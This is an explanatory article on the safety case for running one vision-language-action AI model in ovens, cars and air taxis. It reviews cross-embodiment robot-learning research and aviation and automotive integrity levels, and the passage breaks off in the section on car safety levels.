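# One AI program for cars, aircraft and household appliances: the safety case

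## What does it mean to run many kinds of machine with one AI program?

Most machines that contain a computer run software that engineers wrote only for that kind of machine. The program in an oven holds a temperature, the programs in a car manage its brakes and lane keeping, and an aircraft has its own flight-control software. Over the past few years, robotics companies have developed a different approach. They train one large neural network that takes in camera images, often with an instruction in words, and outputs movements, and they hope to use it in more than one kind of body.

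Later systems followed the approach of Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes how the company trained a model that handled both text and pictures to generate robot actions directly. In one trial, researchers set a can of Coca-Cola on a counter among framed photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data, because the model had learned to link her name to her picture from internet data. The industry adopted Google's term for such a network, vision-language-action model (VLA).

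If training on pictures from the internet can help a model steer a robot arm, perhaps training on data from cars can help it steer an aircraft. Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025) reported that the Chinese carmaker XPENG said in November 2025 that one model would power its cars, robotaxis, humanoid robots and flying cars. The broadest version of the idea also includes machinery and household appliances. The idea has no single author, and its versions differ considerably.

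Suppose a manufacturer installs one vision-to-action program, which turns camera input straight into control output, in a kitchen oven, a passenger car and an air taxi (a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically with a few passengers). T3's *Chinese EV-maker Xpeng reveals plans to have its flying cars* (2025) describes XPENG's model in this way. In the oven, the program watches the food and sets the heating elements and the fan. In the car it sets the steering, the brakes and the motor, and in the air taxi it sets the thrust of the rotors. The manufacturer has years of good results from the ovens, but this safety evidence can carry over to the air taxi only where the two machines have something in common. What they have in common depends on what "one program" means, and people use that phrase for at least four different things.

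### Four things called "one program"

In the strictest sense, running many kinds of machine with one AI program means that every machine contains the same weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine what the network does. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) sets out the goal of a single "omni-bodied" model for any robot and any task. Rocking Robots' *Video Skild AI shows performance of its general purpose robot brain* reports a claim by one of the company's founders that the same model has already run on several robots without retraining for each scenario. Under this definition, the oven, the car and the air taxi hold copies of one file, so a test in one machine tests the same file that the others run.

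Experience with one kind of machine is weaker evidence about another than it may seem. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) point out in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, a proposal for certifying aircraft software, that different inputs activate different subsets of a network's parameters. Running the network on a hundred thousand photographs of roasting chickens can show that the file is intact and runs properly on its chip, and perhaps that the network copes with a steamed-up lens. On its own, this reveals very little about how the network will handle images of runways.

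In a looser sense, running many kinds of machine with one AI program means taking one base model, a large network trained on broad data, and adapting it to each machine by further training. The adapted models have the base model's training data in common, possibly including its mistakes, but they need not share any weights, because further training can alter all of them. Evidence about that data, such as where the pictures came from and how many were wrongly labelled, applies to every adapted model. Behaviour has to be measured again for each one, because the adaptation is meant to change it. Even cars from one maker may be sold as having the same AI but run different weights. LeiTech describes XPENG's plan to put its full second-generation VLA in some trims and a "Lite" version in cars with a single AI chip. The Lite version is distilled, meaning that engineers train a smaller network to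 imitate the larger one.

Sometimes a company uses one network design, one chip and one set of tools for collecting data, training and testing, but trains a separate model for each machine. XPENG (2026) describes roughly this arrangement for its cars and humanoid robots, saying that they share computing, data infrastructure, control and safety technologies, while each develops specialised capabilities for its own hardware and tasks. A year earlier the company had talked of one model, so launch announcements are a poor guide to which sense of "one AI program" applies. With separate models, the evidence that carries over between machines is about the chip's failure rate, or whether the testing software counts errors correctly. Engineers need this evidence, but it doesn't show what a given trained model does at a road junction.

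Finally, one agent running at a distance can send commands to many devices. Chain of Thought's *Can a language model actually control a robot?* (2026) gives the example of a 3D-printable robot dog that takes spoken instructions through the Gemini APIs, the interfaces by which outside software calls Google's models. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) imagined a household assistant that does the taxes, orders food and controls the appliances. Such an arrangement may have only one running program, but that program can be far from the machinery. It sets the oven to 200 degrees, and the oven's own thermostat controls the heating. Evidence about how often the agent misunderstands an instruction applies wherever people give it that instruction. The effect of a wrong or late command depends on the device. A two-second delay makes little difference to an oven, but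 a car at 100 km/h travels about 56 metres in that time.

This discussion assumes the strictest sense of "one program", in which the oven, the car and the air taxi run identical weights, because that promises the most sharing. Data from robots are scarce, and a program that learns from every machine has more data to learn from. Engineering is also expensive, and a company would like to pay for it once. XPENG spent 2.85 billion yuan on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026), and its newest model is learning from mechanical arms and boats that the company does not make. Faults, too, need fixing only once. If the cars' records show that the program makes mistakes in low sun, corrected weights can reach the air taxis before any of them has met the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance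 of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, offer some theoretical support by citing a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even when the repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating. However, they cite it for fleets such as commercial aircraft, where every machine does much the same job, whereas a repair made for cars is an untested change for ovens.

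Running all these machines with one program is a worry because they differ in nearly everything that affects safety. An oven can burn down a house, but it stays in one place and somebody can usually switch it off. A car moves among strangers who never agreed to the risk, and an air taxi cannot pull over. Different authorities regulate them, under rules that grew out of different accidents. According to Viet Nam News' *Google X founder sees physical AI reshaping industries and labour*, Sebastian Thrun, a pioneer of self-driving cars, told a forum in Seoul in September 2026 that a user can often spot and correct a wrong answer on a screen, while a mistake in the physical world may do damage at once. Current safety engineering is also a poor fit for a program meant to run "any machine, anywhere". Rueß observes that it deals with deterministic systems in well-defined settings and usually relies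 on a human operator as the last resort.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Engineers have standard terms for comparing the dangers of such different machines. A *hazard* is a state of a machine that can lead to harm, such as an oven heating with a plastic tray inside, a car accelerating without a command, or an air taxi whose computer has the wrong value for the aircraft's tilt. A hazard does not always lead to harm. The car's driver, for example, may brake in time.

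*Risk* is usually calculated as the severity of a harm multiplied by its expected frequency. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula and conclude that when severity is fixed, the only way to limit risk is to put a bound on frequency. An outcome a thousand times worse has to be a thousand times rarer to carry the same risk. The number of faults also depends on the size of the fleet. If a fault occurs once in a million hours of use, a million ovens, each on for an hour a day, will produce one such fault a day on average.

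A *safe state* is a condition that a machine can enter after a fault so that it no longer endangers anyone. A failed train stops, and a failed oven turns off its heat. A car can also stop, which is usually right but is wrong on a level crossing. An air taxi has no safe state in the air, so it must keep flying until it has landed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but must also open anywhere in an emergency. The safe state depends on what is happening outside the machine, and something has to detect that.

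Engineers grade each function by the harm its failure could cause. This grade, called an *integrity level*, sets how rigorously a team must develop and check the function. Each industry has its own grading scheme. In the illustrative aircraft analysis by Durand and colleagues, failure to detect the runway counts as "major" and a wrong pitch angle as "catastrophic", so software that supplies the pitch angle must meet much stricter requirements than software that detects the runway.

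Aviation rules also require engineers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that verify them. This is not hard for conventional oven software, where a requirement to cut the power above 300 degrees corresponds to a line of code that does so. A *learned component* has no such line. Its behaviour comes from parameters, often millions of them, that training adjusted automatically against examples, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Durand and colleagues treat the network as a black box and scrutinise its data and measured performance. Bloomfield and Rushby think that very high confidence requires a better understanding of the network's inner workings than is currently possible, and they would trust the learned part as little as possible. Both groups would use conventional parts to limit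 what the learned part can do.

A manufacturer has to settle such matters in a *safety case*, a document that consists of claims, evidence, and an argument that leads from one to the other. For the oven, the top claim might be that it will not start a fire in an ordinary kitchen, and the evidence might include ten thousand hours of cooking without an overheated pan. In the argument, the manufacturer has to explain why those hours resemble use in ordinary kitchens, and what cuts off the heat if the program is wrong. Whether evidence from one machine can be used for another depends on this argument. The manufacturer could copy the ten thousand hours into the air taxi's safety case, and the record would still be true of the same weights, but there would be no argument connecting it to a claim about landing.

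### Harm without a malfunction

If the oven's relay sticks and the element keeps heating after the program has switched it off, that is a malfunction, because a part did not do what its specification required. But the program can also mistake a plastic tray for a ceramic dish and heat it while the relay, camera and chip all work perfectly. Thrun gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a red light for a green one. When a program makes this kind of mistake, no part has broken, and a self-test would find no fault.

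Engineers knew about this kind of accident long before neural networks. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during the descent, they produced a burst of spurious signals, as expected. The software's developers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs and software both met their requirements. The car industry calls the effort to prevent such harm "safety of the intended functionality". This effort relies heavily on prototypes and simulation, because there is little past experience with machines that do something new. Bloomfield and Rushby report the criticism that even massive experiments of this kind remain incomplete.

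Learned components somewhat blur the line between a part's failure and a limit of its design. Strictly, a part fails only if it doesn't meet a requirement. Leveson notes that if a driver brakes too late to avoid a collision, nobody would say that the brakes had failed. But nobody can write a requirement for every picture a camera might take, so a network's misreading of a traffic light could be called either a failure or a design limit. Bloomfield and Rushby count any departure from expected behaviour as a failure, even where the expectation is only implicit, and so treat current AI as a significant source of component failures. The choice of word matters less than the remedy, since sturdier relays and a spare camera protect against breakage but do little about a program that misjudges a clear picture.

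### Why safety belongs to the whole system

By Leveson's reasoning, the program can't be called safe or unsafe without considering the machine it controls and that machine's surroundings. She argues that one can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but that calling the valve safe is meaningless without describing the plant around it. Firing a gun may be perfectly safe in an empty desert but is obviously dangerous in a crowded shopping mall, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places. Similarly, if the shared program sends the command "power to zero", it ends the danger in an oven but crashes a hovering air taxi. In a car, the same command may be harmless or may leave a family stationary in the fast lane.

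The loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 shows how dangerous a change of setting can be. The ship was not on its normal route. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit this type of ship and, with the high spring tides, could not reach the upper car deck, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The ferry then left with its bow doors open. The crewman responsible for closing them was asleep, and the captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light. Water spread across a car deck without dividers, the ship capsized, and 193 people died. A sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open, so the open doors alone did not decide the outcome. According to Leveson, the people who designed the ship, designed the harbour and planned the traffic each made sensible decisions based on what they knew, but nobody saw the whole system.

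The system being analysed can also include more than the machine itself. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the victim under a self-driving Cruise taxi, which then dragged the person for several yards. An analysis that covered only the taxi's own driving would have missed this situation, because the taxi did not cause the first collision.

Evidence about a component is still useful. Durand and colleagues assign their runway detector its own required failure probability, which they can do because the detector does not operate the aircraft's controls and other subsystems monitor and bound its output. Each machine's safety case can use a measured error rate, provided that it also explains what happens when the error occurs. But Leveson notes in a footnote to her valve example that even reliability can depend on surroundings, such as excessive heat or magnetic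 interference. This is a minor qualification for a valve, but a network that works from camera images takes its surroundings as input, so an error rate measured in kitchens is evidence only about kitchens.

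## How far can one model control machines with different bodies?

Researchers have used a single set of weights to control robot arms, wheeled robots, a walking robot and a small drone. An oven, a passenger car and an air taxi are harder to control with one model because they have so little in common. A robot arm may need seven numbers for each command, while a car needs about three (for steering, brakes and motor) and an oven perhaps two (for the heating elements and the fan). The machines also have cameras that point at different things and need commands at different rates.

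### How one network serves several bodies

Engineers call a network that chooses actions a *policy*. In its general form, as given in *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of models for drones and two-armed robots, a policy is a function

*a* = π(*o*, *ℓ*, *q*)

where *o* stands for the camera images, *ℓ* for an instruction in words, *q* for the machine's readings of its own joints, if it has any, and *a* for the action. The weights inside π can stay the same from one machine to the next, but the length of *a* cannot. For an arm with *n* joints and a gripper, it is *n* + 1 numbers.

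The network first turns its inputs into *tokens*, which are lists of numbers that all have the same length. *Scaling Cross-Embodied Learning* (Doshi, Walke and colleagues, 2024) describes CrossFormer, a policy in which each token has 512 numbers. A smaller network, the image encoder, converts each camera picture into a grid of tokens, one for each region. A simple projection converts the joint readings into tokens. In many newer models, the words of the instruction become tokens too. A robot with three cameras supplies more tokens than a robot with one, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

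The tokens then pass through a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer updates the numbers in each token based on the numbers in other tokens. This lets the network combine the word "cup", the part of the picture that shows a cup and the current position of the gripper. A transformer accepts sequences of different lengths, so the robots don't all need the same arrangement of sensors.

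To generate commands, CrossFormer adds extra tokens to the sequence and passes their final values to an *output head*, a small last layer that produces as many numbers as the robot needs. CrossFormer has four heads. One outputs seven numbers for a single arm, another outputs 14 joint positions for a pair of arms, and a third outputs 12 joint positions for a four-legged robot. The fourth, for navigation, outputs two numbers that mark a waypoint, the spot the robot should move to next.

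CrossFormer is a single program in that every robot runs the same file of 130 million weights, but no robot uses all of them. The four-legged robot in the tests had no camera and supplied only 59 numbers about its own body, so the image encoders and the heads for other bodies were not used when it walked. Even a hundred hours of faultless walking would not have tested those parts. This is an example of what Durand and colleagues point out about aircraft software, that different inputs activate different parameters.

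Alibaba's Qwen team chose a common action format over separate heads for Qwen-RobotManip, a model that controls robot arms and hands (*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, 2026). Every robot's command uses the same list of 80 numbers. Each of two arms has 29: seven for its joints, nine for the position and orientation of the hand, one for a gripper and 12 for finger joints. The other 22 are spare and could hold, for example, the speed of a wheeled base. A one-armed robot fills in one arm's block and leaves the rest at zero, and a mask keeps the empty places from counting during training. A short text prompt names the robot so that the network can adjust its output to that body.

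Fixed places are not enough, because the same number can mean different movements in different recordings. A leftward hand movement may be a positive number in one laboratory's recordings and a negative one in another's. The team even found datasets that used different joint-angle conventions for the same model of robot. The team therefore expressed each hand movement relative to the camera, so that movements that look alike in the picture have similar numbers, whichever robot makes them.

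The team measured what this contributes with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. It trained a policy on about 6,000 demonstrations from a two-armed robot called CobotMagic and 130 from another robot, the ARX. It then gave the ARX four jobs that none of the ARX demonstrations had covered: stacking plates, stacking blocks, putting fruit on a particular plate and dropping paper balls into a bucket. With the full common format, the ARX succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts (55%). It succeeded in five (12.5%) when the team kept the fixed places but dropped the camera-relative movements, and in three (7.5%) when the team just joined each robot's raw numbers together and filled the gaps with zeros. With only 40 attempts, the 55% is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

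The main commercial argument for a shared program is that it has more data to learn from. Pooling data from many machines helps only if the numbers represent the same quantities on all of them. A second ablation illustrates this. With the common format, the model's errors on unfamiliar tasks fell steadily as the team raised the share of the training data it used from 1% to 100%. Without the format, the errors in hand movements were larger and rose and fell unpredictably.

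The common format works because all these robots move a hand through space in view of a camera. An engineer could easily assign two of the spare numbers to an oven's heat and fan speed, but thousands of hours of arm movements would teach the network nothing about those two numbers, because turning up the heat doesn't move anything in the picture. The network's ability to recognize objects might carry over, such as telling a plastic tray from a ceramic dish. When an oven appears in the Qwen team's examples, it is an object for the robot to handle, and the instruction is to turn a black knob on its door.

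### One policy in many robots

In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024), Yang, Glossop and colleagues trained one policy on 18 datasets of manipulation, navigation and driving. A move to the left shifts the picture in the same way whether the camera is on a robot's wrist or the front of a vehicle, so they lined up the axes of all the datasets. Since the wrist cameras mostly pointed down at a table, "forward" for a vehicle became "down" for an arm.

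Adding navigation data gave the policy a 20% higher success rate at manipulation than a policy trained on manipulation alone, and adding manipulation data improved navigation by 5–7% on four robots. The policy could also control a small drone and a wheeled robot with an arm without training data from either. The datasets included recordings from cars, but the policy controlled only arms, drones, walking robots and wheeled bases.

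To combine data from such different machines, Yang and colleagues rescaled every dataset's actions to lie between −1 and 1. An output of 0.5 might then mean a few centimetres for an arm and several metres for a vehicle, so each machine needs its own code to turn the number back into a distance. If a shared program worked this way in a car and an air taxi, a mistake in that code could cause a crash even if the network worked well, and testing the network in other machines would not reveal the mistake.

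CrossFormer, released later the same year, was trained on 900,000 recorded movements from 20 kinds of robot. Averaged over all the test robots, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 67% for the same design trained only on data from the robot in question and 51% for the best earlier methods. But Doshi and colleagues say their results do not yet show significant positive transfer, meaning that data from one body did not clearly improve performance in another. They found only that one network could learn to control all these bodies without getting worse at any of them.

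CrossFormer also flew a drone, but only at a fixed height. The training data included no drones, so the researchers used the navigation head, which outputs two numbers that can describe only a point on a flat surface. In effect, the network steered the drone as it would a ground robot. The researchers made one flight in each of three places. Even if all three had gone perfectly, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. The experiment makes it plausible that a network can apply steering skills learned on the ground to flight, but it provides no evidence about climbing, descending or landing.

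The researchers also ran the earlier policy by Yang and colleagues on one of their robot arms, with a camera looking over the arm's shoulder. The earlier policy never succeeded, although both policies had trained on the same recordings from that type of arm. Doshi and colleagues suspect it had not learned enough from this camera position, because it could take in only one view at a time. If they are right, moving the camera can matter as much as changing the robot's body.

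An average over several bodies can also hide a very weak result. If a navigation model succeeded in 95% of attempts on a wheeled robot and 45% on a humanoid, the average would be 70%, even though the model failed in more than half of its attempts on the humanoid. A manufacturer that had tested only the wheeled robot would have an excellent test record and no measure of how often the humanoid failed.

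It could also be hard to find the cause of such a failure. In *From Seeing to Experiencing*, He, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a navigation model on 100 hours of video from various robots, improved it by trial and error in simulation, and ran it on wheeled and four-legged robots in cities. The model chooses waypoints, and a separate controller moves the wheels or legs. If one robot did badly with such a model, the waypoints might be unsuitable for its body, its camera might sway too much, or its controller might follow good waypoints badly. Engineers could not tell which from the success rate alone, so they would not know whether to change the shared model.

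### How similar do two machines have to be?

A policy trained on one machine can fail on another that is very similar. *UniLatent* (November 2026) describes an experiment with three makes of robot arm, the Franka, xArm and Sawyer. All three have seven joints and a gripper with two parallel jaws, and in the experiment they accepted the same command format. The researchers trained policies on 300 simulated demonstrations per task with the Franka. These policies succeeded in 80–97% of attempts at closing a box, putting a cup in a bowl and pushing a ball into a goal on the Franka, but in 0–5% on the other two arms.

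The task, the camera position and the rest of the scene stayed the same. The main change was the look and shape of the arm, which takes up a large part of the picture and hides different things behind it. The researchers then rendered about 110,000 pairs of simulated images, in which two arms held their grippers in the same pose, and trained an image encoder to give both images in a pair the same internal description. Average success on the new arms rose to 76.0%. In tests on real arms, with ten demonstrations of each task on the new arm, the method succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts. The gap can therefore be narrowed a great deal, but only with new work for each pair of machines.

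These were fairly small policies that had learned from a single arm, and there is mixed evidence that a large model trained on many robots does better. The Qwen team trained its model on about 38,100 hours of material covering many robots, including the Franka and the UR5. It then trained the model further on simulated tasks using only the AgileX robot, and tested it with other arms in the AgileX's place. According to *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, under difficult conditions the model succeeded in 60.8% of attempts on the AgileX, 42.9% on an ARX arm, 22.8% on a UR5 and 5.9% on a Franka. π0.5, a leading rival, did worse, averaging 7.5% on the three other arms with the same kind of command.

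The model's original training included many examples of the Franka arm, but this did not ensure good performance on that arm after further training on a different one. Success also fell as the arms became less like the AgileX. The ARX closely resembles it, the UR5 has a similar reach but a different arrangement of joints, and the Franka differs most. An oven, a car and an air taxi differ from one another more than any of these arms do. *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, a survey published this September (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026), still lists transfer between bodies among the field's open challenges.

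### Combining household work, driving and flight

For many years, separate groups of researchers built models that handle objects and models that navigate, using different command formats and tests. A few recent models do both. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) presents a single model that handles objects, navigates and predicts trajectories, with a prompt that specifies which body it controls. *OneVLA* (2026) reports that training on navigation and object handling together improved both.

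*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, reports that Qwen-VLA scored 97.9% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 59.6% on RxR, in which an agent follows written directions through a building. LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its practice scenes, so the Qwen team's other model scored 98.2% even without large-scale robot training. A high LIBERO score is therefore poor evidence that a model could work in an unfamiliar kitchen, let alone control an unfamiliar machine.

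NavFoM, presented in *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025), probably covers the widest range of vehicles of any model, but it only navigates and cannot pick anything up. Its developers ran it on four-legged robots, humanoids, drones and wheeled robots. Their reproducible real-world tests consisted of 110 cases in a five-by-five-metre space, in which a robot followed instructions, searched for objects or tracked a target. They evaluated its driving on datasets of recorded drives, where a wrong prediction has no effect on the traffic.

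Xiaomi, which makes phones, household appliances and cars, has come closest to combining the road with the home. Its *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) describes one model trained on both household robot tasks and driving. The engineers also trained versions on different mixtures of data, and their average scores reveal how the two subjects affect each other:

| Training added to the starting model | Household robot tasks | Driving tasks |
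|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot data only | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Driving data only | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in four stages | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Training on robot data alone did not improve the model's driving. Training on driving data alone made it worse at robot tasks, and its score for finding where to grasp or place an object dropped from 38.7 to 26.3. When the engineers mixed the two kinds of data, the robot score rose slightly, but the driving score was 2.2 points lower than with driving data alone. This is *interference*, in which learning one subject damages performance in another.

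The engineers overcame the interference by training in stages, beginning with robot tasks and then adding driving. The final model was the best at both, and they conclude that the two domains strongly reinforce each other. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because the last two stages taught the model to reason in writing and then rewarded it for good answers. Some of the improvement may come from this extra training and not from the order in which the domains were taught. A fair test would give the versions trained on only one domain those stages too. Still, the experiment shows that one network of this size can be good at both domains, and that mixing them carelessly in training can make it worse at one. An update meant for the cars could therefore make the same program worse at kitchen tasks.

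In most of these tests, the model answered questions about pictures, such as what a car should do next. It did not operate a car. For a test of route planning, Xiaomi's engineers attached a separate planner and trained the combination further on driving. The combined system had to predict the car's path for the next four seconds from one forward-facing picture, the car's current state and a navigation command. It scored 91.0 on a scale that combines safety, comfort and progress, just ahead of a specialised planner's 90.4. But this adapted model was not the one that took the household tests. *MiMo-Embodied* lists action models for robots and action models for driving as separate next steps.

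*Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) presents a model that covers household work, driving and indoor navigation by describing every action in ordinary language. The model takes a picture and a sentence, such as an instruction to pick up a red cup, and generates a video of what would happen next. Using language avoids incompatible command formats, since "turn left" makes sense for almost anything that moves, but it leaves out the exact numbers that a steering motor needs. Developers can use the videos to train and test other policies, but the model itself does not control any machine. About 5.9 million of its training samples showed manipulation, and only about 200,000 showed driving.

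The differing reports of interference do not really contradict each other. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* notes that Qwen-VLA's developers found no significant loss from training on several types of robot together, but they checked this on two benchmarks, and robot arms are more like each other than like a car. The survey also points out that even models that combine skills are still tested on each skill separately. None of these results comes from a model that controls a road car, a passenger aircraft and a kitchen appliance with the same weights.

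### Control rate, delay and chip size

A control policy has to choose the right action in time. CrossFormer sent commands to its navigation robots four times a second and to its pair of arms 20 times a second. At 100 km/h, a car travels about seven metres between commands at the first rate and 1.4 metres at the second. An aircraft that balances on several rotors typically needs corrections hundreds of times a second. This is one reason to have a large network choose waypoints and a separate controller handle the balancing, as in the drone experiment. In an air taxi, the shared program would almost certainly decide where to go, while flight software made for that aircraft would carry out those decisions.

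Developers can partly compensate for a slow network by having it produce a *chunk*, a series of commands for the next few moments. To control a pair of robot arms, CrossFormer predicted 100 commands at once, which is five seconds of movement at 20 commands a second. That is reasonable for two arms at a table, but a car on a motorway would travel almost 140 metres if it carried out the whole chunk without using new camera images.

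Bigger networks make the problem worse. Doshi and colleagues warned in 2024 that as models grew, they might become too slow for robots that need frequent commands. The language-and-vision part of Qwen-RobotManip has about 4 billion parameters, some 30 times as many as the whole of CrossFormer. The Qwen team ran it on a remote server and exchanged pictures and commands with the robot over WiFi. While the robot carried out one chunk of commands, the server computed the next, so the robot did not have to pause. But the robot still acts on a picture taken before the latest change in the scene, and if the connection drops, it soon runs out of commands. A robot arm can wait for the connection to return, and an oven can fall back on its thermostat, but an air taxi would need everything essential on board.

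The speed of the chip can even change how a machine behaves with the same weights. Qwen-RobotManip starts each chunk from random numbers and refines them in several steps. One version of the model, which also uses a record of the robot's recent movements, moved jerkily with four steps. With ten steps the jerkiness went away, and average success in one set of tests rose from 63.3% to 70.9%. If a car's chip had time for ten steps and a cheaper chip in an appliance had time for only four, the appliance would behave measurably worse with the same weights. A manufacturer that wants to rely on tests from another machine therefore has to match the settings and the timing as well as the weights.

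Memory is a more basic obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, 4 billion parameters take up 8 gigabytes. A car can carry a computer with that much memory, but the small controller in an ordinary oven usually has a few megabytes at most, and often much less. Putting a car-grade computer in every oven would be expensive. If every machine instead used a network small enough for the oven, that would limit how capable the car could be. The remaining choices are to run the network on a computer outside the oven or to compress it.

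Engineers can compress a network by storing each weight with fewer digits, removing weights that seem to matter little, or using distillation, the method behind the Lite version of XPENG's driving model. Storing each weight in half a byte would shrink the eight gigabytes to two, still far too much for most ovens, so a very small controller would need a distilled network or something simpler.

For safety purposes, the compressed network is a different program. A distilled network shares no weights with the original and learns to match its answers only on the examples engineers show it. Suppose the large network and the small one each misjudge 100 of 10,000 kitchen pictures. They may be wrong about different pictures, and the small network's errors may include the plastic tray that the large one recognised. Rounding the weights is a milder change, because the new weights follow from the old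 ones by a fixed rule, but it can still reverse close decisions, which are often the ones that matter. The original's test results are a good guide to what to expect and where to look for trouble, but engineers still have to test the compressed network.

The case for running the car's program on an oven is weak. The oven's chip can't run that program, so the oven would need either a different program or hardware it doesn't otherwise require. The benefit is also unclear, since recognising food and setting a temperature are much easier than driving.

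### What companies share between their products

Most commercial products share less than the phrase "one program" suggests. Skild AI comes closest to the strictest sense of the phrase, with a single model for many robots. The evidence for this is the company's own account, and robots are more like each other than like an oven or an aircraft.

Within a year, XPENG went from publicly describing one model for all its vehicles and robots to describing a shared set of tools and parts, with separately developed behaviour on top. Even among its cars, the full driving model and the Lite version have different weights. The flying car has to go through its own aircraft certification whichever model it uses.

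The change in XPENG's wording fits the research. A company that tries to put one network into both cars and humanoids will run into incompatible commands, interference between tasks, and chips with different limits. Building specialised models with shared tools avoids most of these problems. But XPENG has not said that these were its reasons, and a description written for investors or customers may leave out a good deal. The specialised models may all have begun as copies of one base model, which would give them more in common than the description implies.

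Tesla also develops cars and humanoid robots, and assigns different chips to them. Results about speed, heat or hardware faults in the car's computer therefore would not automatically apply to the robot's. The cars and robots could still share weights, since one file of weights can run on two kinds of chip if both have enough memory. But if Tesla compressed a network to suit one of the chips, they would be running different weights.

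Household appliances are best suited to control by a single remote agent. A home assistant on a server can already set an oven's temperature, start a washing machine and lower the blinds, if each device accepts commands over the network. Each appliance has a short list of permitted commands, so the assistant doesn't need a common action format for hands and wheels. The oven doesn't need a large chip either, because the assistant runs on the server. The assistant may still misinterpret an open-ended request.

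This is the easiest way to make one AI program control many machines, but it is also the least like the original idea. The assistant could send a destination to a car or an air taxi just as it sends a temperature to an oven. Other programs would then do the driving and flying, so the safety of the journey would depend mostly on them.

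## How do the costs of failure differ between an oven, a car and an aircraft?

Every industry bases its integrity levels on the harm a failure could cause, but the scales differ. Level A is the strictest in aviation and the most lenient in cars. Some scales also limit how often a function may fail.

### Aircraft

Aircraft engineers start with a *failure condition*, the effect that one or more failures or errors would have on the aircraft and on people. They sort these conditions into five classes. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes, a condition with "no safety effect" is only an inconvenience, and a "minor" one might force a routine change of flight plan. A "major" condition could injure passengers or make the crew's work much harder. A "hazardous" one could kill a small number of people, and a "catastrophic" one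 would kill several, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

The acceptable average probability per flight hour falls with severity, from about one in 1,000 for a minor condition to one in 100,000 for a major one, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. No single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition either, however unlikely that failure is.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials believed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions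 and divided the allowance equally:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The calculation therefore contains two rough estimates and a round number. The FAA does not treat the result as a target accident rate, and it does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

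Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at a measurable rate. A mistake in software has no such rate, and complex software can be in too many states for anyone to test them all. Aviation therefore relies on *development assurance* for software, which is a planned programme of reviews and tests to find errors in the requirements, the design and the code. The most rigorous programme, level A, is for functions that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition. Levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor conditions, and level E to no safety effect.

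The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted this scale for small aircraft that take off vertically, making the acceptable risk depend on the aircraft's use as well as its type. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024) places an air taxi that carries paying passengers or flies over crowded areas in "Category Enhanced", in which a catastrophic condition requires level A and a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. One passenger's death makes a condition catastrophic, whereas the threshold for a large aeroplane is two deaths. EASA explains that it expects a very large number of flights and that the public will expect them to be safe. For a private aircraft with no more than one passenger seat, a catastrophic condition requires only level C and may be a hundred times as likely.

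### Cars

The car industry's standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers choose a level by rating a hazard in three ways. *Severity* runs from S1, for light and moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries likely to be fatal. *Exposure*, from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. *Controllability*, from C1 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or other people to avoid the harm.

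*Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système* (Quéré and Baufreton, 2017), a presentation from an industry working group, gives the example of a car whose headlights go out. The failure is most dangerous at night on an unlit road, and the outcome depends on whether the driver can stop somewhere safe. An engineer might rate the severity S3, exposure E3 and controllability C2.

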